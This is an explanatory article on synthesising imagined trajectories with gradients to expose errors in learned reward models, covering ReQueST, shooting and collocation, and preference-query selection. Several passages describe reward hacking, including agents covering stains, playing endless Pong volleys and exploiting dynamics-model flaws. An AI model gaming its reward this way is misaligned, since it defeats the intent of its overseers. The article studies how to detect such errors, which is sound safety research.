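# Gradient-based synthesis of trajectories for finding errors in a learned reward model

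## Reward models, dynamics models and questions about imagined behaviour

Gradient-based trajectory synthesis is a way to find errors in a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly a person would rate a piece of behaviour. An optimiser searches for a sequence of actions with an informative predicted score, usually a very high one, while a second network predicts how the world would respond to those actions. A person then rates the imagined result. If the person's rating differs from the reward model's prediction, it reveals an error before any machine has acted on it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation.

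The method addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. Such an agent learns to avoid a cliff by falling off it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent in simulation to collect apples in an arena with open edges. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. These falls were harmless, but mistakes outside simulation can do real damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

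A reward model trained on human feedback can still be wrong about situations the agent has not encountered. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that earlier methods asked people to evaluate what the agent had done in its environment, so a robot had to drive into a ditch before anyone could label that as bad. If the robot never goes near a ditch, the reward model extrapolates from ordinary driving. The extrapolation may be accurate, but an optimiser that later maximises predicted reward will go to the states where it is highest, and those may well be states that nobody labelled.

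### Two networks and their data

A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, for example with a robot's position or a camera image. An action *a* is what the agent does next, and a new state *s′* follows. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ), and a rollout is the trajectory that results from applying a sequence of actions, either in the real environment or in a model of it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The true reward R(s, a, s′) is the number the person would give the transition from *s* to *s′* under *a* if asked. Nobody has a formula for R, and asking takes the person's time, so the reward model R̂ approximates it from the answers so far. The dynamics model, also called a world model, approximates the environment by predicting *s′* from *s* and *a*.

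Training a reward model is ordinary supervised learning. People supply labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its predictions fit them. The form of the label varies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which they preferred. Write R̂(A) for the predicted reward summed over clip A. The network then implies a probability for each choice:

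P(A preferred to B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B))

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. Training moves these probabilities towards the choices people made. Reddy and colleagues instead have the user mark each transition as good, unsafe or neutral. Their network outputs a probability for each class, and the predicted reward is the average of the classes' fixed values, weighted by those probabilities. With values of 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, a transition that the network rates 90% good and 10% unsafe gets a predicted reward of −0.1, because the large penalty outweighs the higher probability of good. In the apple experiment of Rahtz and colleagues, people drew a curve over a clip's length to show how the reward should rise and fall.

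A dynamics model can be trained without human judgements. It trains on recorded triples of state, action and next state, so the environment supplies the right answer. The training does require a lot of data with broad coverage. Rahtz and colleagues collected 160 person-hours of people exploring their arena, about 10 million frames, compared with 10 person-hours of drawing reward curves. This effort is easier to justify because one dynamics model can serve many tasks, since the physics stays the same when the goal changes. Coverage is the harder requirement. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, locate the exploitable errors of dynamics models in regions where the training data are sparse, and a person who explores carefully will provide very little data from beyond the cliff edge.

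### False positives and reward hacking

Suppose an office manager trains a reward model on camera footage in which clean floors count as good and coffee stains as bad. Amodei and colleagues imagine that a robot rewarded for the absence of mess might cover the mess with something opaque. If the robot drags a rug over a stain, the floor looks much like the clean floors in the training footage, so the reward model scores the trajectory as good. The manager, who watched the robot move the rug, does not, which makes the trajectory a false positive. A robot that has learned to do this is reward hacking, which means obtaining high predicted or specified reward without doing what anyone wanted.

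The literature uses the term "reward hacking" more loosely than this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as the existence of a state and action whose predicted reward far exceeds the true one. It helps to distinguish such a false positive from reward hacking, because a false positive does no harm if no agent ever reaches it. A definition also has to specify how bad the behaviour must be, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures against a baseline policy. In its traffic example, autonomous cars that maximise average speed block the highway on-ramps, so the highway flows freely but the cars on the ramps stop completely, and the result is worse than typical human driving.

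Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a true reward and its proxy as hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean, and the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 under the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2. If the proxy also counted the bedroom, there would be no such reversal. They also prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions avoid every reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. A learned reward model will never meet that standard. As they acknowledge, this is a worst-case result, and it does not establish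 whether a given optimiser will reach a reversal that matters.

Optimisers do reach errors in learned reward models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. Predicted reward rose while the actual game score plummeted. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong when they collected labels only at the start of training. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. The labels covered the agent's early behaviour, so the reward model had little training data for the states the agent visited after its behaviour changed.

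### Where queries come from

A query is a trajectory, or a pair of trajectories, given to a person to label. From the discussion above, the choice of queries appears to matter a great deal, and they can come from three sources.

Recorded data is the safest source because everything in it really happened and asking about it puts nobody at further risk. An algorithm can also rank all the candidates at once. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches a fixed dataset for the pair of clips on which an ensemble (several networks trained for the same task) disagrees most, or for the pair expected to provide the most information. But ranking can only select from clips that were recorded, and recordings of careful drivers won't show a car going into a ditch.

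Rollouts of the current policy show the states that the agent visits. This is a great strength because the agent optimises predicted reward and so often reaches false positives, which the person can then correct. Christiano and colleagues drew their queries this way throughout training, and it fixed the Pong problem. The drawback is that the agent has to act, so a person can label a dangerous state only after the agent has really visited it. Policy rollouts also depend on the situations used in training. An agent that always starts next to its goal has no reason to cross the map, so nobody will discover a trap on the far side until someone starts the agent there.

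Synthesis in a dynamics model removes both restrictions. The optimiser can construct whatever trajectory is needed, and the car can go over the cliff any number of times because the crash is only imagined. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, separates the active synthesis of queries from the selection of existing ones by ensemble variance. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, picking its queries from candidate plans that a planner has already rolled out in a learned dynamics model. No form of synthesis can guarantee that the trajectory would happen that way in reality.

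Synthesis is not always the better choice. Reddy and colleagues tested their reward models on digit classification and a navigation task. When starting conditions were the same in training and test, ReQueST did no better than methods that used real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. It outperformed them on those two tasks when the agent started from points that training had not covered. Someone who expects deployment to look just like training, and who can tolerate accidents, has little reason to use imagined behaviour.

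### The value of a label

Ideally one would pick the query whose label helps most. The standard measure of this is the value of information, which Reddy and colleagues define as the gain in performance, in the environment of deployment, of an agent that optimises the updated reward model. Let G(R̂) be the true reward that an agent collects there when it optimises R̂, and let *y* be the label the person might give. Then, for a candidate query τ,

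VOI(τ) = E_y [ G(R̂ retrained with τ and y) ] − G(R̂ as it stands)

where E_y is the average over possible labels, weighted by how likely each is. The definition attaches no value to a label that makes the reward model more accurate in some corner if the final agent behaves the same afterwards.

Nobody can compute this for a large problem. Evaluating a single candidate means considering every way the person might label it, retraining the reward model for each labelling, finding the best policy for each retrained model, and averaging over everything that policy might do. In ReQueST's car-racing experiment, a query has 50 transitions with three possible labels each, which allows 3⁵⁰, or roughly 7 × 10²³, different labellings. An optimiser would have to repeat the whole calculation at each step of its search. The calculation also depends on the true reward, which the method is trying to learn,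 and on the environment in which the agent will finally operate, of which Reddy and colleagues assume no knowledge.

Practical methods maximise an acquisition function, an easily computed proxy for how useful a label will be. ReQueST has four, which favour ensemble disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward and novelty. The one favouring high predicted reward targets false positives. The eventual agent will seek out whatever the reward model scores highest, so a person should look there first. These proxies can mislead, however. Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose their comparisons, called it a crude approximation, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. They named the expected value of information as the ideal and left it to future work.

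### The loop from recordings to deployment

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Someone records trajectories in the real environment and trains a dynamics model on them. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random actions for simplicity, while Rahtz and colleagues paid people to explore and to keep away from danger.
2. An optimiser synthesises a query. It adjusts a sequence of actions, and in some versions the states too, by following the gradient of the acquisition function back through the networks.
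3. A person watches the imagined trajectory and labels it. (In the 2019 experiments this "person" was a program with access to the true reward.)
4. The new labels join the old ones, and the reward model trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is content with what the reward model scores as good and as bad.
6. Only then does an agent act in the real environment. Both teams used model predictive control, in which the agent plans a sequence of actions in the dynamics model, carries out the first part and plans again.

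Step 2 needs a reward model that can already make some useful predictions, so the first round requires initial data. Reddy and colleagues began with a few labelled demonstrations of mediocre quality, and Rahtz and colleagues with imagined rollouts of random actions. Step 5 also lets the person inspect the reward model by watching a video of behaviour it rates highly, which is much safer than deploying the agent to see what it does.

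The search in step 2 relies on two learned models, and either may be wrong. A trajectory may score highly because of an error in the reward model, which the label can correct. It may also score highly because the optimiser has found an error in the dynamics model (model exploitation), in which case the person is judging a trajectory that could never happen.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a maze. One imagined path reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a valid path takes seven. A person asked which path does the task better may well choose the shorter one, and the reward model then trains on a preference for walking through walls.

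## How predicted reward is differentiated back to the actions

To synthesise a query that might expose a false positive, an optimiser must find actions that lead to a high predicted reward. It can use gradients instead of trying action sequences at random, because the reward model and the dynamics model are both neural networks. Calculus gives the exact rate at which a network's output changes with a small change in an input. Multiplying these rates along the path from action to state to reward gives a direction in which to change each action to increase the predicted reward.

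### The gradient for one action

Write f for the dynamics model, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). If the model predicts a spread of possible next states, take the average, as Reddy and colleagues do. To keep the formulas short, let the predicted reward depend only on the state the agent reaches. The reward model of Rahtz and colleagues works this way, since it looks at a single camera frame at a time. Over n steps the predicted return, meaning the sum of the predicted rewards, is

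J = R̂(s₁) + R̂(s₂) + … + R̂(sₙ)

With the starting state fixed, J depends only on the actions. A small change in aₜ has no effect on earlier states, but it shifts sₜ₊₁, which shifts sₜ₊₂, and so on to the end. The chain rule adds up the effects on all the later rewards:

∂J/∂aₜ = Σₖ R̂′(sₖ) · Fₖ₋₁ · Fₖ₋₂ · … · Fₜ₊₁ · Bₜ, for k from t+1 to n

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Bₜ is the derivative of f with respect to the action, and measures how much a small change in aₜ changes the next state. Each F is the derivative of f with respect to the state, and measures how much a small change in one state changes the next. R̂′(sₖ) is the slope of the reward model at sₖ. For k = t+1 there are no F factors, because the action affects that state directly. When a state consists of many numbers, F and B are matrices called Jacobians, and the formula stays the same. If the reward model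 also takes the action as input, the term ∂R̂/∂aₜ is added to the sum.

Nobody computes this sum term by term. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, starts at the last state and works backwards. Let gₖ be the total effect on J of a small shift in sₖ. Then

gₙ = R̂′(sₙ), gₖ = R̂′(sₖ) + gₖ₊₁ · Fₖ, and ∂J/∂aₜ = gₜ₊₁ · Bₜ

so a single backward sweep yields the gradients for all the actions. With camera images the chain has more links. The dynamics model of Rahtz and colleagues keeps a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, from which a decoder network draws a frame of 96 by 72 pixels, and an 11-layer reward model scores that frame. The slope R̂′(sₖ) is then itself a product, of the reward's sensitivity to the pixels and the pixels' sensitivity to the hidden state.

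In a small example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line, and each of its four actions adds a number between −1 and 1 to its position. The person's true reward at position s is s/2 up to position 2, and 0 beyond it. The reward model was trained only on labels for positions 0 to 2. It predicts s/2 everywhere, which is correct only up to position 2. The dynamics model is perfect.

Here every F and every B equals 1, and the slope of the reward model is always 1/2. The first action shifts all four later positions, so its gradient is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The second action shifts three positions, so its gradient is 1.5. The third action has a gradient of 1, and the fourth has a gradient of 0.5 because it shifts only the final position.

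Suppose the optimiser starts with all actions at 0 and moves each by a tenth of its gradient. After one update the actions are 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the agent ends at 0.5. On the fifth update the final position passes 2. The gradients stay the same because the reward model has the same slope on both sides of 2. After 20 updates all four actions have reached their limit of 1, and the agent visits positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The predicted return is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5, while the true return is 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.5. Walking to position 2 and staying there would have given a true return of 3.5.

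Labeling this trajectory reveals the error, because a person gives 0 at positions 3 and 4, where the reward model predicted 1.5 and 2. More labels at positions between 0 and 2 would not have revealed it, however many were collected, because the reward model was already exact there.

### The search

The same procedure works for networks of any size, as long as they are differentiable.

1. Choose a starting state, usually a recorded one, and set the actions to zero or to small random values.
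2. Apply the actions in the dynamics model to get a rollout.
3. Score the rollout by summing the predicted rewards, or with another acquisition function.
4. Backpropagate the score through the reward model and the dynamics model to get a gradient for each action.
5. Move each action a little way along its gradient, and clip it to the permitted range. Reddy and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.
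6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the score stops rising or the computing budget runs out, then show the last rollout to the person.

Reversing the sign of the score makes the optimiser look for behaviour that the reward model scores as bad. The weights of both networks stay frozen. If the optimiser could also change the reward model's weights, it would raise the score most easily by making the model predict a high reward for everything.

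Optimising an input against a fixed network is an old idea. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered along a gradient until a network misclassifies it. In feature visualisation, a researcher alters an image until some unit in a network responds strongly, to see what the unit detects. Reddy and colleagues cite feature visualisation as an inspiration, and a reward-maximising query similarly shows what the reward model scores as good. Someone making an adversarial example normally knows the right answer, because a photograph of a cat with faint noise added still shows a cat. But a synthesised trajectory may be far from any labelled example, so somebody has to look at it to find out whether the score is wrong.

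The dynamics model is also a fixed network in the same chain, and the optimiser can find adversarial inputs to it just as well. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that a dynamics model trains on recorded behaviour, while gradient descent selects actions only for their effect on the score, whether or not they resemble the recordings.

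### Shooting and collocation

The procedure above is a shooting method. The optimiser repeatedly adjusts the actions based on the trajectory they produce, much as a gunner corrects the aim after seeing where a shot lands. In some versions of ReQueST, it also adjusts the first state. The dynamics model computes every later state from the previous state and action, so the trajectory always matches the model's predictions.

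Collocation makes the states into variables too. In the example on the line, the optimiser would choose eight numbers, four actions and four positions. A penalty then keeps the positions roughly consistent with the actions:

J − w · Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

Each term in the sum is the squared gap between a chosen state and the state that the dynamics model predicts. ReQueST's general form is a collocation method in which a weight λ sets how realistic a query has to be. Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ to denote shooting.

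With a finite weight w, the gaps do not close completely. On the line, setting the derivatives to zero shows that each gap equals the shooting gradient for that step divided by 2w. For w = 1, the gaps are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the trajectory visits positions 2, 3.75, 5.25 and 6.5, although four real steps can reach at most 4. The trajectory ends at 4.25 for w = 10 and at 4.025 for w = 100. The first gap is the largest because a jump there raises the reward at every later position.

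Permitting such jumps can help the search. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot the task of pushing a thermos with a stick. Shooting did not find plans in which the robot picks up the stick, because few action sequences lead to that. Their collocation method, LatCo, began with plans in which the stick flew through the air by itself and pushed the thermos, then gradually changed them into plans that a robot arm could carry out. LatCo alternates between improving the plan and adjusting a separate penalty weight for each step, so the weight increases at steps where the plan still violates the dynamics.

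Each penalty term connects only two neighbouring states, so collocation also avoids the long products of derivatives in the shooting gradient. A computer can evaluate all the steps in parallel, because no step depends on the result of the previous one.

For images, choosing states directly would mean choosing pixels. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) describes planning in pixel space as computationally infeasible, and its version of collocation optimises latent states, which are compressed descriptions of the images. In ReQueST's car-racing experiment, an encoder reduces each frame from 12,288 numbers to 32. Optimising latent states also makes the results look more realistic, because most arrangements of pixels look like noise and the decoder tends to produce images like those it trained on.

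A trajectory from shooting always agrees with the dynamics model, so the errors it exploits are the model's own. The search is also local and often gets stuck. Collocation can exploit the same errors, and can also leave gaps between its planned states and the states the model predicts. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, show imagined states that run in a straight line through a barrier because the optimiser has settled on a path with small violations of the dynamics spread along it.

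They also found a subtler failure that no penalty weight can fix. They took states far from a goal and looked for a small change to each that would make the dynamics model predict the goal as the very next state, with an action of zero. A tiny step along the gradient was enough to create such an adversarial example. A collocation optimiser can insert the altered state into a trajectory, and the model then predicts a jump to the goal. Because the altered state differs very little from the one that should be there, the penalty stays close to zero even though the trajectory is impossible.

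Ignoring the gradients with respect to the states doesn't work by itself. Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable loss is insensitive to those gradients, its minimisers can't be exactly the trajectories that obey the model. Their planner, GRASP, blocks the gradient through the state inputs but keeps the gradient through the actions. It also pulls every predicted state towards the goal and adds random noise to the states so that they can escape bad paths. Every 100 iterations, it runs some ordinary shooting steps to bring the plan back into line with the model. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials at a horizon of 40 steps, compared with 1.6% without the shooting steps and 46.6% with the state gradients left in place.

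### Vanishing, exploding and flat gradients

In the example on the line, every F was 1, so the influence of the first action reached the last position undiminished. This rarely happens in real dynamics. In a 50-step rollout, the first action affects the final state through 49 factors of F. If each factor shrinks a shift by 10%, only about 0.6% of it remains at the end, and the last reward contributes almost nothing to the gradient for the first action. If each factor enlarges a shift by 10%, the effect grows about 107-fold, and a step size that suits the last action will change the first one far too much.

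Psenka and colleagues make this precise for linear dynamics, s′ = As + Ba, with the aim of minimising the squared distance to a goal. Gradient descent becomes unstable once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. Suppose A enlarges some direction by a factor λ greater than 1 and the actions can push the state in that direction with strength μ. For shooting over T steps, the largest curvature is then at least 2μ²λ²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾, which grows exponentially with T. For collocation, it is at most 6(1 + ‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), whatever the horizon. With a one-dimensional state, A = 1.1, B = 1 and 50 steps, shooting has a curvature of about 131,000 and needs a step size below about 0.000015, while collocation can use steps of about 0.1.

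The experiments with learned dynamics went against collocation, despite its apparent advantages. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Psenka and colleagues measured on the block-pushing task, with 500 trials per setting. The cross-entropy method, which uses no gradients, samples many action sequences and concentrates on the better ones.

| Planner | 40 steps | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
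| Shooting with gradients | 51.0 | 37.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| Cross-entropy method | 61.4 | 30.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Collocation (LatCo) | 15.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRASP | 59.0 | 43.4 | 26.2 | 16.0 | 10.4 |

Plain collocation was the worst planner at every horizon. It was also slow, taking a median of almost ten minutes to find a successful plan at 40 steps, compared with 18 seconds for shooting. All four planners deteriorate badly as the horizon grows, even though each call to this dynamics model covers five actions, so 80 steps apparently take only 16 calls. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LatCo, which Rybkin and colleagues designed for an agent that keeps collecting data and retraining its model. The theorem limits the largest curvature, but it does not cover adversarial states or paths through barriers, since a linear system has neither.

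These figures measure success inside the learned model. A plan that reached the goal through a flaw in the model counted as a success, so the table shows how hard the optimisation is but not how well the plans would work in reality. Query synthesis is easier than planning in one respect, because a planner has to reach one particular goal, whereas any trajectory with a high predicted reward can serve as a query.

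Gradients can also be too small to be useful, even over a short horizon. ReQueST's reward model is a classifier, and the slope of a predicted probability p with respect to the network's raw score for that class is p(1 − p). This slope falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Where the classifier is almost certain that a state is neutral, the gradient gives the optimiser very little indication of where the good states might be.

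The example on the line has the same problem after its first round of labels. If the retrained reward model predicts 0 from position 3 onwards and the optimiser starts again from the old query, the slope at position 4 is zero, so the fourth action doesn't change. Reversing that action would take the agent from 3 back to 2, where the predicted reward is 1, but small changes to the action leave the predicted reward at 0.

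Sparse rewards are zero except at rare events, so they are flat almost everywhere. Rahtz and colleagues drew reward curves by hand that rose as the agent approached an apple, so the score could change well before the agent ate anything. They also tried labelling only the moment of eating as good. They suspected that this made trajectory optimisation harder, because the optimiser would have to make large and very specific changes to the actions before the score changed at all. They couldn't test this because the reward models trained on sparse labels were too poor. Their suspicion seems likely to be right, and planners for goal-reaching tasks commonly work around the same problem. For example, Agrawal and colleagues reward every predicted state, not just the final one, for being close to the goal.

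Even a score with well-behaved gradients can have local optima, where every small change lowers the score although a large one would raise it. Psenka and colleagues plotted the distance to the goal along a successful trajectory and found that the agent first had to move away from it. An optimiser that only takes improving steps will not find such a path unless it starts near it. Restarting from different random actions helps, and in query synthesis a mediocre local optimum still gives the person something to label. A more serious problem is that when a round of reward-maximising queries contains no false positives, the reward model may be sound, or the optimiser may have been stuck.

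Predicted reward can be differentiated with respect to an action only if the action can vary continuously. A button press that is either on or off has no such derivative, and neither does "turn left" unless it is possible to turn slightly less. Rahtz and colleagues had contractors explore the arena with a keyboard, which gives only discrete commands, but their trajectory optimiser needed to adjust movements continuously. They therefore varied the strength of each key press at random during recording, so that the dynamics model would learn the effect of the values in between.

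Hand-written reward terms can also break the chain of derivatives from reward to actions. The reward curves of Rahtz and colleagues peaked next to an apple, which would have led the agent to stand beside it forever. They therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when the agent ate an apple and the apple vanished. The slope of such a threshold is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The optimiser that made their queries used only the learned reward, so it could still rely on gradients, but the deployed agent needed the bonus and had to plan without them.

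### Searching without gradients

The simplest alternative is random shooting, in which the planner rolls out many random action sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method refines the sequences over repeated rounds. In Agrawal and colleagues' version, the planner draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, rolls them all out in the dynamics model and selects the 30 with the best scores. It then fits a new normal distribution to those 30 and draws again. After 30 rounds, the planner uses the mean of the distribution as its plan.

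Both methods need only a score for each rollout, so they work with thresholds, black-box simulators and, given a suitable sampling distribution, discrete actions. Reddy and colleagues note that ReQueST could use a gradient-free optimiser if its environment model were not differentiable.

Sampling requires many more rollouts. The settings above require 9,000 for one plan, whereas the gradient planner in the same experiments made 100 updates, each with one rollout and one backward sweep. A gradient also gives much more information than a score. A car-racing query in ReQueST has 50 steps with three controls each, so one backward sweep gives 150 derivatives. Estimating them by changing one control at a time would take 150 extra rollouts for every update. Sampling becomes less effective as the number of controls grows, because good sequences make up a smaller share of all possible sequences. When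 Agrawal and colleagues planned whole-body movements with 48 numbers per action, the cross-entropy method did worse than gradient planning at the longest horizon.

How much time gradients save depends on the settings. On the block-pushing task, Agrawal and colleagues report that gradient planning took seconds to a couple of minutes, while the cross-entropy method took a few minutes to over half an hour. Psenka and colleagues found no time saving for successful plans at 30 steps, where the median time was 25.3 seconds with gradients and 23.6 seconds with the cross-entropy method.

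Gradient planning is faster than the cross-entropy method but not necessarily better. When Agrawal and colleagues used an ordinary dynamics model, gradient planning pushed the block to its target in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 92% for the cross-entropy method, and was more prone to exploit errors in the model. They then retrained the dynamics model on recorded states and actions, each shifted slightly in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error. This adversarial training smoothed the optimisation landscape, and gradient planning's success rate rose to 92%. The result is encouraging for query synthesis because the training uses only existing recordings and needs no simulator.

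Rahtz and colleagues used gradients to synthesise queries and random shooting to control the agent. Each time the controller replanned, it rolled out 128 random sequences of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest predicted return and carried out its first 50 actions. Every sequence was some number of turns in one direction followed by walking straight ahead, which is a sensible way to reach an apple but leaves most possible behaviour unexplored. Even with that restriction, and with 50 machines sharing the rollouts, an episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes to run.

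## Driving comparisons synthesised with known dynamics

Query synthesis can fail even when the dynamics model is perfect, as a driving study shows. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) synthesised pairs of short trajectories for a simulated car and asked people which they preferred. Their optimiser used the car's equations of motion, so it had no learned dynamics to exploit, and the car could drive every trajectory shown.

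The researchers used comparisons because demonstrations and numerical ratings work badly for driving. People may not want a car to drive them the way they drive, and it is hard to give a manoeuvre a precise score. Synthesising trajectories also let the researchers ask about choices between two bad outcomes, which rarely arise in ordinary driving.

### Candidate rewards and the person's choice

The reward model in this study is much simpler than a neural network. It is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities that a programmer has chosen to measure:

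R̂(τ) = w · Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + … + w₅Φ₅(τ)

The five features measure distance to the road's edges, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The algorithm learns only the five weights w.

The model of the person's choice is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their clips. With a linear reward it depends only on the difference in features between the two trajectories, φ = Φ(A) − Φ(B):

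P(A preferred, given w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ))

Sadigh and colleagues keep a probability distribution over all possible weights rather than a single estimate. The distribution starts out uniform over a five-dimensional ball. When the person chooses A, the algorithm multiplies the density at each weight vector w by the probability of that choice under w, so weights under which A was unlikely lose most of their density.

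### Volume removal

Such an update reduces the density's total below 1, and one would normally rescale the density so that it adds up to 1 again. The volume removed is the size of the reduction before rescaling. A question that removes a lot of volume would seem to rule out many candidate rewards.

Let P̄(A) be the probability of the answer A, averaged over the current distribution. The answer A then removes 1 − P̄(A), which is the same as P̄(B). Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the acquisition function takes the worse case:

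V = min{ P̄(A), P̄(B) }

Its highest possible value is 1/2, which it reaches when the candidates, averaged together, make the answer an even bet.

The average over w has no convenient formula, so the algorithm estimates it from samples drawn with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the density is high. For a fixed set of samples, the average is a smooth function of the feature difference φ, which depends smoothly on the positions and speeds of the cars. These depend on the controls through the equations of motion, so the chain rule from the previous section still applies, with the derivatives of known equations in place of those of a learned dynamics model.

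The optimiser adjusts the starting state, the other car's controls and two control sequences for the person's car, over a horizon of five steps. Both trajectories share the starting state and the other car's behaviour, so the person compares only two ways of driving through the same situation.

### The driving study

Sadigh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated user who knew the true weights. They measured the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the sampled weights point the same way as the true ones. One baseline drew two weight vectors from the current distribution, optimised a trajectory for each in a random scenario and showed the user the pair without checking how informative it was. Another used the volume-removal score but picked the highest-scoring pair from a sampled set instead of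 optimising a pair.

Synthesis beat both the unselected pairs (t = 122) and the sampled set (t = 35) in paired tests on 2,000 measurements. These large t values indicate that the differences are reliable, but they don't measure how large they are. After 200 questions, the distribution had concentrated close to the true weights.

In a further test, the algorithms could choose the feature difference φ directly, without having to find trajectories that produce it. Selecting good questions still helped, but synthesis no longer beat the sampled set, which shows that its advantage came from searching over trajectories. A sampled set covers the five dimensions of φ quite well, and a search through it can't get stuck in a local optimum, but it covers the space of whole trajectories badly. This is an argument for synthesis in problems with many controls and long horizons, although the optimisation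 is also hardest there.

In the study with real people, each person answered 10 questions, and the learning started from a reference distribution instead of a uniform one. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving optimised for their learned weights and for two altered versions of those weights. People preferred the driving from the learned weights. But most people's learned weights were very similar, so the study did not show that anyone could personalise their car. Sadigh and colleagues attributed the similarity to the features and the simulator.

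*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) found the same uniformity in a driving task in which 10 users each answered 150 questions. About 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving. The method selected questions ten at a time because repeating the sampling and optimisation for each question is slow.

The hand-coded features do seem to be part of the problem. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, added a feature computed by a neural network trained on the comparisons themselves. In a driving scenario from earlier work, this predicted people's choices better than hand-coded features alone and gave a distinct result for each user. With fixed features, asking more questions can't correct some errors. For example, if no feature measures whether the car signals before changing lanes, two trajectories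 that differ only in signalling always get the same predicted reward, whatever the person answers.

### Two identical trajectories

A worse defect of the volume-removal score is that two identical trajectories achieve the highest possible score, even though comparing them provides no information. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions*.

The proof is short. For a question with K options, the expected volume removed is

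1 − Σ P̄(q)², summed over the K possible answers q

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, a minimum reached when they are all equal. No question can therefore score above 1 − 1/K. If all the options are the same trajectory, every candidate w gives each of them a probability of 1/K, and the question reaches that limit.

The score measures only how unpredictable the answer is. An answer can be unpredictable because the candidate rewards disagree about it, which is what the algorithm is after, or because the person would be tossing a coin. Suppose that just two candidates remain and that they are equally likely: the person values speed, or the person values caution. The table compares four questions with invented probabilities. (The last column will be explained shortly.)

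| Option A or option B | P(A) if speed matters | P(A) if caution matters | Volume removed (V) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake, or stay behind | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Overtake with a wide gap, or stay behind | 90% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Stay behind, or stay behind | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stay behind, or hit the car | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |

Volume removal correctly rejects the last question, whose answer is obvious. But it ranks the identical pair as high as the best question and higher than the second question, which would have taught the algorithm a good deal.

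Sadigh and colleagues proved that, apart from errors in sampling and search, their method removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% of that volume is guaranteed with about three times as many questions. The guarantee is correct, but the volume removed is the wrong quantity to measure. Ten questions that each compare two identical trajectories would remove 99.9% of the volume, because each one halves the density everywhere, but after rescaling the distribution would be exactly what it was at the start.

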